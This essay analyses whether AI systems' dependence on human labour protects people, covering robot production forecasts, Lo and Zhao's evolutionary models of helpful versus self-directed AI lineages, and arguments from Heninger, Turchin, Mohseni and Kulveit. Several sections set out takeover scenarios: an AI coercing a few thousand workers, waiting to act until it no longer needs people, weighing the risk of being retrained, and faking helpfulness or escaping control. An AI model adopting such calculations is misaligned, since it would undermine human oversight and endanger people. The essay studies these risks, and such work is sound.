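Robots may do 99% of a job and still need a person for the rest. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and pulling fibre-optic cable through crawl spaces. He thinks companies will usually find it cheaper to pair a specialised robot with a person who brings it parts and fixes it than to buy a humanoid that does everything.

Small failure rates compound in a long supply chain. If 100 steps must all succeed and machines complete each one unaided 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds 99% of the time. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining improvement would take.

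Cotra expects general-purpose robots to close these gaps together, as happened with language models. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but coding, conversation and essay writing arrived at about the same time, when developers trained models on a very broad range of text. Progress on physical work may be slower, because the internet supplied the text but contains much less data on how it feels to do physical tasks such as freeing a jammed conveyor.

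### Routes without humanoid robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoids. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. These machines might not need chip plants or transformers.

Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. Engineers can build aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A hand made of steel and plastic may never match one that heals. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently give this route a very low probability. It is the hardest part of her forecast to check, since progress might not show up in counts of robots or automated factories.

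### When AI directs and people do the manual work

Both expect a weaker milestone to come first, in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the manual work it describes. AI would then still depend on people for physical labor, but no longer for expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply, though he hopes people would refuse.

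Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. For the weaker milestone, Lee still thinks it would take tens of millions, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. They differ partly because they imagine different numbers of robots. Cotra's thousands of people would fill gaps left by millions of robots.

They would disagree even with those robots in place. If the work now takes 30 million people and robots do 99% of it, 300,000 full-time jobs remain. If robots do 99.99%, 3,000 remain. But a mine that needs a person for an hour a week still needs someone within reach. If 100,000 sites were like this, and each was too remote to share a worker, AI would need 100,000 people, even though each worked only an hour a week.

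Cotra cares how many people an AI system would need because a hostile system that needed only a few thousand might get by with those it could coerce or win over.

### What robots do for a living now

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong. The number is rising fast. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments for the first half of 2026 above 22,000. By the end of September, Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

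Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. For the first half of the year, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. All the counts show rapid growth.

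Few of these robots do the kind of work that AI systems depend on. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and about 19% served or guided customers. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

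TechNode's report classifies more than 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, but "commercial" may well include guides and performers. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025.

Some humanoid robots work in factories. Counterpoint reports that groups of AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot, another Chinese maker, had announced successful tests at the battery company CATL, but not production use.

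Specialised machines do far more of the work than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use, mostly arms that move along several axes, and more than 600,000 new ones in 2025. At that rate, factories would have installed about 75 industrial robots in the first half of 2026 for every humanoid that went to a factory or warehouse. Yet even in South Korea, which has the most robots per worker, manufacturers employ about nine people for each robot, compared with a world average of 66. This fits Lee's expectation that people and specialised robots will keep working side by side.

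### Data centres, chip plants and power lines

Meta has gone furthest toward the repair work described earlier. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company uses robots to move racks and take inventory at several sites. Meta is still testing robots for swapping cables, restarting servers and reseating parts, and they are slower than technicians. According to Techstrong IT, the tests are in Iowa and Ohio, and the robots need human supervision and have trouble with battery life and complex surroundings.

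| Task | Company | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Moving racks, taking inventory | Meta | In use |
| Swapping cables, restarting servers, reseating parts | Meta | Supervised tests |
| Drilling floors for server racks | DEWALT and August Robotics | Pilot |
| Clearing cables and inserting a transceiver | Microsoft | Laboratory demonstration |
| General work by 143 humanoids in Michigan | Hyperscale Data | Announced plan |

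Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* describes a drilling robot that does one job thousands of times per building. Microsoft set a harder task, in which one robot arm pushed tangled cables aside while another plugged a transceiver into the cleared port. Humanoid.guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment* reports that the Michigan plan was to start with 30 humanoids, with assembly due in the third quarter of 2026, but an order for robots does not show that they can do the job.

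Chip plants are harder to assess. Lee believes that machines already do most of the routine work and that people mainly fix the machines. If so, the remaining jobs are the hardest ones to automate. Cotra wants researchers to measure how automated TSMC and the power industry are, and to track how many people AI needs each year. That count would be a better measure of self-sufficiency than the number of humanoid robots.

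In the power industry, robots are better suited to inspection than to repair. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, mainly for inspection, security and surveillance. One of these robots might find an overheating transformer but could not replace it.

### How fast robots could multiply

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Parts would also run short, especially reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of one essential type of reducer each year, and a humanoid needs six, so current supply allows at most 500,000 humanoids a year.

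They conclude that the industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. IDC, which doesn't assume such a leap in ability, forecasts about 510,000 in 2030.

These figures allow a rough check on Cotra's forecast. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would have made about 7.5 million humanoids by then. A robot working 140 hours a week works as many hours as three and a half people, so this fleet could match about 26 million workers. That is within the range Cotra guesses AI needs now. But the robots would have to match people in skill, rarely break down and nearly all work for the AI industry. Self-sufficiency by early 2031 therefore seems possible only if almost everything goes right,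 or if AI finds another route.

Her ten-year forecast allows more time. If the leap in ability came at the end of 2030 and production followed the same path, then held at 10 million a year, there would be about 27 million humanoids by the end of 2035. Making enough robots would then be less of an obstacle than making them skilled and durable enough by about 2030. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for manufacturing looks too long for the first 100 million robots if demand is that strong, but his doubts about when a good enough robot will exist are harder to answer.

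Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots. A simple equation shows what this would add. Let a fraction $f$ of all robots, $R$, work on making new ones, let each new robot take $w$ years of robot labour, and let robots last $L$ years on average:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R\left(\frac{f}{w} - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

If half the robots build new ones, each new robot takes $w = 1$ year of labour, and robots last five years, the population grows at a rate of 0.3 per year and doubles in 2.3 years. Cutting $w$ to a tenth of a year would cut the doubling time to under eight weeks, and factories and raw materials would then probably limit growth.

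Final assembly takes very little labour. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers could produce 10 million humanoids a year, or roughly 80 to 250 per worker. But $w$ also includes the labour needed for the mines, parts, power and factories themselves, so it could be many times larger than the labour for assembly alone.

The equation also shows why Lee's worn elbow motor matters. If half the robots make new ones and each new robot takes a year of labour, the growth rate is negative when robots last less than two years. The robots would then die out unless people built more, however many there were at the start.

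## Models of humans and AI as two dependent populations

The equation for robots that build robots does not include people. Lo and Zhao modeled the human and AI populations together to see whether AI systems that need people to rescue them from failures would evolve to help people, as Samuel Butler supposed.

### Helpfulness as insurance

In each AI generation, an instance either provides a service to people, such as public-health work, or uses all its resources to copy itself. The service takes a fraction $c$ of those resources. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour "aligned" and the second "self-directed". Here "aligned" describes only behaviour, so a system that helped people purely to get more computing would count as aligned. AI researchers often use the word to describe a system's goals.

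Instances that share a model family or training method form a lineage. Each lineage has an inherited probability of helping, $f$, which in a large lineage is also the share of instances that help.

With probability $p$, a generation brings a shared failure that hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in common software or a loss of power. People then restore each helpful instance with probability $s$ and each self-directed one with probability $1-s$. If people never make mistakes, $s$ is 1, and if they restore instances at random, it is 0.5. The average number of instances that each one leaves in the next generation is:

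| Behaviour | Normal generation | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people | $m(1-c)$ | $sh_H + h_A$ |
| Only copies itself | $m$ | $(1-s)h_H + h_A$ |

Here $m$ is the number of new instances one instance can pay for in normal times, $h_H$ (human restoration) is what an instance gains if people restore it, and $h_A$ (autonomous restoration) is what AI systems can recover without people.

Helping slows copying in normal times but is an advantage after a failure. Suppose $m = 2$, $c = 0.10$, and AI systems cannot recover by themselves. People restore every helpful instance and no others, with $h_H = 1$. The table shows what is left of four lineages after 19 normal generations and one failure.

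| Share that helps | Instances for each one at the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 43,000 |
| 50% | 99,000 |
| 100% | 71,000 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure destroys it. The one that always helps loses nothing in the failure but grows slowest in generations without one. Lo and Zhao simulated six lineages with these settings and random failures, and the one that helped half the time became the most common.

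### The share that selection favours

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that eventually outnumbers the others is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

$$p\log\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f(2s-1)h_H\big] + (1-p)\log\big[m(1-fc)\big]$$

A slightly larger $f$ raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best value of $f$ the two changes cancel:

$$\frac{p(2s-1)h_H}{(1-s)h_H + h_A + f(2s-1)h_H} = \frac{(1-p)c}{1-fc}$$

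Solving for $f$ gives the favoured share of helpful behaviour:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)\,(h_A/h_H)}{2s-1}$$

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts the rescues that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the third subtracts what AI systems can recover on their own. The growth factor $m$ drops out because it multiplies every lineage equally.

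With $p = 0.05$ and $c = 0.10$, the favoured shares are:

| Autonomous restoration relative to human, $h_A/h_H$ | Perfect accuracy, $s=1$ | $s=0.9$ | $s=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if people identify helpful instances perfectly, helpful behaviour disappears when AI systems can recover about half as much on their own as people can restore. If people identify helpful instances less than about 74% of the time, helpful behaviour does not evolve even in AI systems that cannot recover at all without people. Equal dependence gives no lineage an advantage over another, as with bacteria in a legume's roots.

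Helping also has a limited benefit when failures are rare. If a failure came once in 100 generations and helping still caused a 10% loss, the share could not exceed 10%, however good people's judgement was.

People could also give the instances they favour extra resources in normal times, rather than only waiting for failures. If these resources are worth a fraction $B$ of an instance's normal yield, every instance in the favoured lineage helps when $(2s-1)B \geq c$. At $c = 0.10$, the reward must be at least 10% of normal yield with perfect accuracy and about 17% with an accuracy of 0.8. The condition closely resembles the one for legumes that send extra sugar to the bacteria that feed them.

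### How much help people need

Some help may not be enough. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful instances raise the growth rate of the human population and self-directed ones lower it:

$$\text{human growth rate} = g + E\,[fu - (1-f)v]$$

The human population would grow at rate $g$ without AI. Helpful AI activity adds a benefit $u$, self-directed activity does harm $v$, and exposure, $E$, rises with the number of AI instances per person. If exposure can rise without limit, human growth eventually depends on whether the total benefit exceeds the total harm, which requires the helpful share of AI activity to be above $v/(u+v)$. If $u$ is a little over twice $v$, the required share is 0.32.

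With perfect accuracy and the same $p$ and $c$ as before, the favoured share falls below 0.32 once $h_A/h_H$ passes about 0.19. At a ratio of 0.2, nearly a third of all AI activity still helps people, yet the human population eventually declines to zero if AI can outgrow it without being rescued. Coexistence therefore fails at a much lower ratio than the 0.53 at which helpful behaviour disappears. An observer who saw AI systems still doing useful work could easily miss the change.

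### How the incentive to help erodes

So far $h_A$ has been a fixed number, and the favoured share falls gradually for higher values of $h_A$. The share changes abruptly if a lineage has to divert resources from copying to gain autonomy. Suppose each unit it diverts to autonomy yields $\zeta$ (zeta) units of autonomous restoration, while the same unit used to help people yields $(2s-1)h_H/c$ units of human restoration. Selection favours whichever use yields more restoration per unit and eliminates the other.

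With $s = 0.95$, $h_H = 1$, $c = 0.10$ and $p = 0.05$, the switch comes at $\zeta = 9$. Just below that value, the favoured lineage spends about 4.5% of its resources on helping people and nothing on autonomy, and just above it these shares are reversed. Lo and Zhao found the same switch when they simulated competition among some 10,000 types over 100,000 AI generations. The AI systems' behaviour would give little warning of the switch, because a technology that required slightly too many resources would have no effect on that behaviour.

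Dependence can also weaken without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances after a failure, each instance's chance of rescue falls as the AI population grows. Suppose $h_A/h_H$ starts at 0.05, which gives a favoured share of 0.45 with perfect accuracy. A fourfold increase in the AI population raises the ratio to 0.2 and lowers the share to 0.31. An elevenfold increase eliminates helpful behaviour.

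If AI can keep growing without human restoration, this loss is permanent. If it can't, failures keep reducing its numbers, and helpful behaviour can return. How thinly restoration is spread across the AI population depends on what has failed. A technician can repair only a limited number of servers a day, but one software patch can restore every copy of a model.

The third weakness is that telling helpful systems from self-directed ones takes effort from the people who do it, while everyone may benefit from the helpfulness that results. Lo and Zhao divide people into careful ones, who make this effort, and indiscriminate ones, who restore instances at random. If both groups benefit equally, the careful people always do worse, and their share of the population falls to zero.

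If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many people are careful. When they judge perfectly and AI has no autonomy, with $p = 0.05$ and $c = 0.10$, no helpful behaviour evolves until about 49% of people are careful. Below that level, being careful only leaves a person worse off. Well above it, careful people can gain more than they lose, and carefulness can spread. This threshold is like those of obligate partners, except that it applies to the share of people who are careful.

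In the model, carefulness spreads through births, so it changes over human generations of 25 to 30 years. In practice, companies and governments decide which systems to restore, so free-riding could appear much sooner. For example, a company might restore the cheapest service and leave it to others to check what that service did.

### No autonomy, or enough to live alone

In another version of the model, people's ability to restore AI increases with the size of the human population. If AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, people can restore less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The number of AI instances per person then falls, which reduces the harm to people and lets their population recover.

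In Lo and Zhao's simulation of this case, the helpful share stays at 0.20, well below the required 0.32, so this protection does not come from better behaviour. People decline, AI collapses, people recover, and then AI grows again. The result rules out a decline to zero but not a severe decline, and a real population that became small enough could die out by chance.

The outcome is different if AI can keep growing by itself. Suppose one generation in ten brings a failure, and capacity grows by 12% in each of the other nine. Those nine generations multiply capacity by 2.8, so to avoid shrinking over time, AI systems would have to retain at least 36% of their capacity after each failure without human help. If they also grow faster alone than people do without AI, Lo and Zhao describe the result as a race.

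Both populations grow at first. More people can restore more AI, which makes helping more worthwhile, but a larger AI population also does more harm if too few instances help. With the settings Lo and Zhao chose ($p = 0.10$, $c = 0.20$, $s = 0.98$), the share of AI instances that help reaches 0.32 only when people can restore about 5.8 times as much as AI systems can recover alone. If the share passes 0.32 in time, human growth and helpful behaviour reinforce each other. Otherwise the human population falls and can restore less AI, so AI helps even less and the human population falls further.

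The outcome depends on chance. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back, and the helpful share passed 0.32 in the fourth generation. In another run with the same starting numbers, there was only one failure in the first generation, so AI grew faster and people declined toward zero. People won the race within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. That figure applies only to these settings and is not a forecast.

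Lo and Zhao's results for this version cover AI with no autonomy and AI with enough autonomy to grow alone, but not the range between. In that range, the equations seem to allow both populations to die out, so a little autonomy could be worse for both than none. AI could save enough from each failure to shrink more slowly than the human population, so it would keep harming the remaining people as both declined.

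### How much depends on the assumptions

Lo and Zhao assume that instances of a lineage act independently, so a lineage can hedge its risk by having only some of them help. But copies of one model may well behave alike. If they all make the same choice, the favoured share is either 0 or 1. With $p = 0.05$, $c = 0.10$ and perfect accuracy, every instance helps as long as $h_A/h_H$ is below 0.16, and none helps above that. At low autonomy, people would be better off than in the original model, but they would lose all the help at once when the ratio passed 0.16.

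Lo and Zhao assume the harm to people rather than deriving it from an account of how AI and people share land, electricity or income. If self-directed activity did no harm, people could survive even if AI did not help them. The division into two behaviours is also too sharp, because an instance that acts only to earn money from customers usually has to provide something they want. Competition for resources could still make a large AI population harmful, but the required share depends on the size of that harm, which nobody has measured.

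The model has no self-limitation in either population, so when the two coexist, both grow without limit, much like facultative partners in the linear model of mutualism. It can therefore show whether both populations would persist under its assumptions, but not how many people there would be once power, chips and land ran short.

A more serious omission is AI's need for people between failures. The growth factor $m$ stays the same however few people there are, although people currently run the grids, replace failed parts and make the chips. An AI population that kept growing as people disappeared would have to be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, not merely good at recovering from failures. The model therefore probably exaggerates how soon AI could outlive people. Its formula for the favoured share is more robust, because $m$ does not appear in it.

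Selection may also be too slow to matter. Lo and Zhao mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to the share of helpful AI that selection favours. When they simulated the adjustment in three cases, starting from populations that human control had made mostly helpful, it typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, which is at least 300 years. The average helpful share stayed above 0.86 during the first human generation, although the long-run shares were between 0.20 and 0.48. Cotra and Lee both expect self-sufficient AI to arrive long before such an adjustment would finish.

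Helpfulness erodes faster when people stop distinguishing between systems. If helping puts a lineage at a 5% disadvantage per AI generation and brings no reward, a fully helpful lineage shrinks to about 8% of its former size relative to a self-directed one within 50 generations, or roughly 25 years. Lo and Zhao also find that penalties for systems judged unhelpful encourage genuine help only if they are moderate, because harsh penalties can favour systems that fake helpfulness or escape control.

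The model does not include foresight. A capable AI system might help people until it could manage without them, or try to influence those who decide what to restore. People can plan too, and could pass laws to fund careful evaluation before free-riding eroded it. Foresight could speed up or prevent the changes that selection would produce.

Nobody has good estimates of the coefficients. For example, there is no record of shared failures from which to calculate $p$. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of coefficients from ranges they considered illustrative. With no autonomy and no rewards, the favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them. With a 20% reward for the instances people favoured, the figure rose to 36.4%. When they instead assumed more frequent failures, better judgement, less burdensome helping and a lower required share, it rose to 99.7%. These percentages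 mainly reflect the chosen ranges, but the comparison suggests that rewards in normal times could help much more than rescue alone.

### A model with governance built in

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches a more hopeful result, largely because the equations include governance as a stabilising force. The variables describe the physical condition, trust and social legitimacy of people and AI agents, along with the agents' development. Reduced to a single variable $x$, a measure of how well the relationship is going, the equation has this form:

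$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b - (q + \gamma + k - u)x - \nu x^3$$

Here $b$ is outside support, $q$ is self-regulation, $\gamma$ is governance, $k$ is the penalty on conflict, and $u$ is mutual benefit. The last term, with strength $\nu$, prevents runaway growth. The model has a single stable state whenever $q + \gamma + k > u$. As in the linear model of mutualism, the forces that restrain growth must outweigh the feedback between partners.

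Suppose $b = 0.1$, $q = 0.5$, $u = 1$ and $\nu = 1$, with no penalty on conflict. Without governance, the relationship can settle at 0.79 or at −0.57, depending on where it starts. With governance at $\gamma = 0.6$, the bad outcome disappears, but the good one falls to 0.39. Governance stabilises the relationship because it enters the equation as extra restraint, and a larger $k$ would have the same effect. The theorem therefore shows how restraint works in equations of this kind, but it doesn't show whether real institutions would provide it.

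The full model also assumes that humans and AI affect each other more symmetrically than they do. Chakraborty derives the equations from one overall score, which the system always moves to increase, so any two variables must affect each other equally. The model therefore rules out parasitism, in which one partner gains from the interaction while the other loses, and its populations can't cycle.

Chakraborty's simulations use a smaller set of equations to track human viability, AI development, governance and conflict, and they allow AI to gain an advantage over people. The standard case scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence. The score was 0.320 without governance, where AI came to dominate, and 0.352 with excessive governance, which held back AI development and the resulting benefits.

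The starting point mattered as well. Chakraborty tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. The system reached coexistence from 52.5% of them, AI domination from 40.5%, and a state with little benefit to either side from the rest. High initial AI development was the main cause of domination. (The resemblance to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence, since they varied the failures and kept the starting numbers fixed.)

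Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency, not as measurements of any society. They suggest that governance could be more useful if it starts before AI becomes dominant. But the model has no equivalent of $h_A$. Its AI agents always need energy, data and maintenance from people, so the model cannot show what would happen when AI no longer needs people to provide them.

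### One evolutionary unit instead of two populations

People may become more dependent on AI too. In Lo and Zhao's main model people are facultative, but an appendix considers people who can either keep the skills to live without AI or rely on it completely. Only those who have kept the skills reproduce when AI breaks down. The favoured share of independent people is the probability of a breakdown in a human generation divided by the fraction by which independence lowers reproduction. If that probability is 10% and independence lowers reproduction by 30%, a third of people stay independent. This share falls as AI becomes more reliable.

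The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that such dependence could eventually join people and AI into a single unit on which natural selection acts. They compare this with the origin of complex cells, in which two kinds of microbe merged (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). People would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). The early evidence Rainey and Hochberg cite includes AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

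This evidence shows influence and dependence, but a new evolutionary unit would also have to reproduce as a whole, a requirement that *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) states explicitly. Current AI systems retain improvements through retraining but do not reproduce in the Darwinian sense, so they can change how selection acts on people without forming a new evolutionary unit with them.

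In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes two routes that could go further. AI lineages might begin to reproduce independently and then form partnerships with people. Their interests could then conflict, and the partnership would need sanctions or partner choice. Alternatively, children might inherit AI from their parents, which Rainey suggests would require only copying the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

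Inheritance could give AI a stake in people's survival, for the same reason that it can favour helpful symbionts. If an AI system spread only when the family using it had children, harming that family would leave fewer copies of it. But companies now copy a model to millions of users whether or not those users have children. An inherited system could also go through dozens of training cycles within one human lifetime, and a version that spread to other families in that time would no longer depend on the original family having children.

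Competition between groups might have a similar effect. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises the proposal as a shift from competition between cultures to competition between combinations of cultures and AI. Groups with more helpful AI might then outlast others. This would require groups to use different systems and keep them, but today people in many countries use the same few models.

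A merger could be stable without being good for the people in it. Hochberg notes that many of the great transitions in evolution reduced autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. Mitochondria, which descend from one of the merged microbes, are extremely numerous but cannot live outside a cell.

Rainey's view of present AI also conflicts with Lo and Zhao's assumption that AI systems reproduce and that natural selection acts on their lineages. If AI is instead closer to a persistent system that its developers keep revising, one retraining run can change the behaviour of every copy. What developers choose to train for would then matter more than which lineages people restore.

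## Would dependence on people protect them or only postpone displacement?

AI systems cannot yet keep running without people. People could lose their lives, their freedom or only their influence, and this dependence might prevent one of these losses but not the others. The main claims about whether dependence protects people rest on different premises.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| An AI that killed its maintainers would destroy itself | It cares about its future, needs many people and cannot replace them in time |
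| The protection ends when machines can do the work | An alternative supply of labour grows and nobody stops it |
| AI could hold power while people do the physical work | It can win over or coerce enough workers, and they cannot refuse together |
| People lose influence even while some remain useful | Institutions serve people mainly because they need their work |

### Why an AI might spare its maintainers

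Heninger's essay for AI Impacts assumes an AI with long-term goals. The AI has to survive to pursue them, and it needs people to survive until it can run its whole supply chain. It would need practice to be confident that it could do this, because even robots with excellent hands would have to learn each skill. An AI that killed everyone before getting that practice would risk its goals on abilities it had never tested.

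If an AI practiced doing without people, they would probably notice. Heninger thinks people would find it much easier to spot an AI making its own chips or running its own grid than to tell whether it was deceiving them about its aims. Lee argues similarly, in the comments on his newsletter Understanding AI, that large factories need permits, materials and skilled workers, so officials and employees would ask what a secret factory was for.

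The premise about goals is the easiest to doubt. Heninger accepts that an AI might have no long-term goals, and that the prospect of its own destruction would then not deter it. Such an AI would also have less reason to gather power, but Heninger concedes that people sometimes kill others and themselves.

Even if every premise holds, the argument applies to only a small share of humanity. Suppose AI systems need 30 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. That is fewer than one person in 250. If including the farmers, doctors and others who support those workers made the total ten times larger, the argument would still exclude about 96% of humanity.

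### Why the protection could be temporary

Butler's comparison of people with horses is not reassuring because, as Mohseni points out, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Mohseni also cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. In both cases, the stronger partner gained another source of what the weaker one had provided.

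Alexey Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could rule a world without people only if it had robots and industry that worked without human help. People could see ordinary robots and factories under construction and intervene. This supports Heninger, but visibility helps only if people object to what they see. Companies already build robots openly because they expect to profit from them, so an AI willing to wait would not need to hide their construction.

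Critics also doubt that an AI would need a complete replacement for human industry before it could do without people. One reader of Heninger's essay objected that it overlooks obvious partial solutions. Existing chips could last for years, for example, so an AI would only need a good chance of having a chip factory before too many of them failed.

In the population models, which side is right depends on whether some small part of the AI population, with its own power supply and robots, would have a positive growth rate without people. If 1% of today's capacity survived and grew at the rate in the earlier example of robots that build robots, 0.3 per year, it would return to today's level in about 15 years. If its growth rate were negative, a larger stock of chips would only delay its extinction. Today's robots need too much human repair for a positive rate to be plausible, but this could change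 well before machines can run the whole economy.

Whether an AI would wait also depends on the risk of waiting. Suppose it puts its chance of managing without people at 60% now and 95% in five years. If nothing threatens it in the meantime, it does better to wait. But if people have a 10% chance each year of retraining or replacing it, it has a 59% chance of getting through the five years, and waiting gives it only a 56% chance of success. Dependence therefore deters an AI most when waiting carries little risk, and an AI that can wait safely is also the one that benefits most as robots become plentiful.

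### Power over people who still do the work

An AI would not have to be self-sufficient to hold power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Turchin likewise says an AI could rule people without independent robots.

Human rulers have always depended on other people's work, and their subjects can limit their power by refusing together to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that these people can question or refuse orders. An AI that could replace police officers but not electricians would still depend on people, but people would have lost one of the main checks on its power.

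Heninger answers that an AI would have to get everyone with the relevant skills to cooperate. These people live all over the world and probably hold very different beliefs, so persuading or forcing all of them would be much harder than controlling a small group the AI had chosen. This answer is good while AI needs tens of millions of people, but weaker once robots have cut the number to a few thousand. Dependence could therefore stop protecting people's freedom years before it stops protecting them from extinction.

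An AI might not need force either. It could pay people well and give the best terms to those who cooperated, much as legumes favor helpful bacteria.

### What indispensable work is worth

Mohseni tests whether people whose work is essential can bargain for a good life, using a model in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI cares nothing about people and gives them resources only because their work raises its output.

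Let $x$ be the share of resources that people receive, and let $\theta$ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without them. If the AI cooperates, it has $1-x$ of the resources at full productivity. Alone, it has all the resources but uses them at productivity $\theta$. It gains from cooperating only if

$$x < 1-\theta$$

Suppose AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive, so people need a fifth of the total to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that would keep half its productivity without people could give them up to half of all resources and still gain. One that would keep 90% would give them at most a tenth, which is half of what they need. The AI's overall capability does not change these limits, because it raises output by the same factor with or without people.

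This condition shows only that a good bargain is possible. A party with enough bargaining power gives the other just enough to keep it working. Suppose people would keep working for as little as a tenth of all resources, and would lose half their former welfare if cooperation broke down. In Mohseni's equations, a sufficiently powerful AI would give them only that tenth, even if it could produce nothing without them. They would then have about 62% of the welfare they had before AI.

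Workers also lose bargaining power if the AI can replace one group of them with another. Mohseni finds that when several groups offer the same work, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however essential the work is. The technicians who replace failed servers would therefore have less leverage than the engineers who make advanced chips. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) describes a similar change in factories, where machines took over craft knowledge and made workers interchangeable. The workers lost bargaining power, and collective action became less effective.

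A union or an international agreement could restore some of that power by getting suppliers to act together. The benefit would go first to whoever controlled the supply, so talk of "human" leverage can hide differences between people. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls computing stays better off than it was before AI until AI is almost independent of people. Everyone else needs AI to care about them much earlier.

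People could still bargain with an AI that no longer needed them if they could make it lose enough in a conflict. In the example, the loss would have to exceed a fifth of the AI's potential output. A loss of 10 units would be enough against an AI that could produce 40 units but not against one that could produce 400. The AI would still be better off without people, so the arrangement would not be mutualism.

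Mohseni discusses a more hopeful argument from the economics writer Noah Smith. Even if AI becomes better than people at every task, its supply will be limited, so people may still find well-paid work in the tasks it leaves. Mohseni replies that this holds only if their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Smith himself notes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, since taking resources from people to make more AI could then be profitable.

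But an AI that doesn't need people won't necessarily harm them. Matthew Barnett has argued that such an AI also has less reason to hurt them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. The danger comes from an AI that could always use more land, energy and materials to pursue its goals, and nobody knows whether advanced systems will have such goals.

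### Losing influence while still useful

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if no AI is hostile. In their view, economies and states serve people largely because they depend on their labour, taxes and cooperation. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, for example, had reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect.

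On this argument, most people could lose influence long before AI stopped needing technicians. A state could get most of its revenue from automated companies while a small part of the population kept the power plants running. Those workers would be indispensable, but the state would have little economic reason to educate or consult everyone else.

Rising incomes could hide a fall in workers' share of output. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 to workers. If it grows to 1,000 and pays them 100, their income rises by two-thirds while their share falls from 60% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

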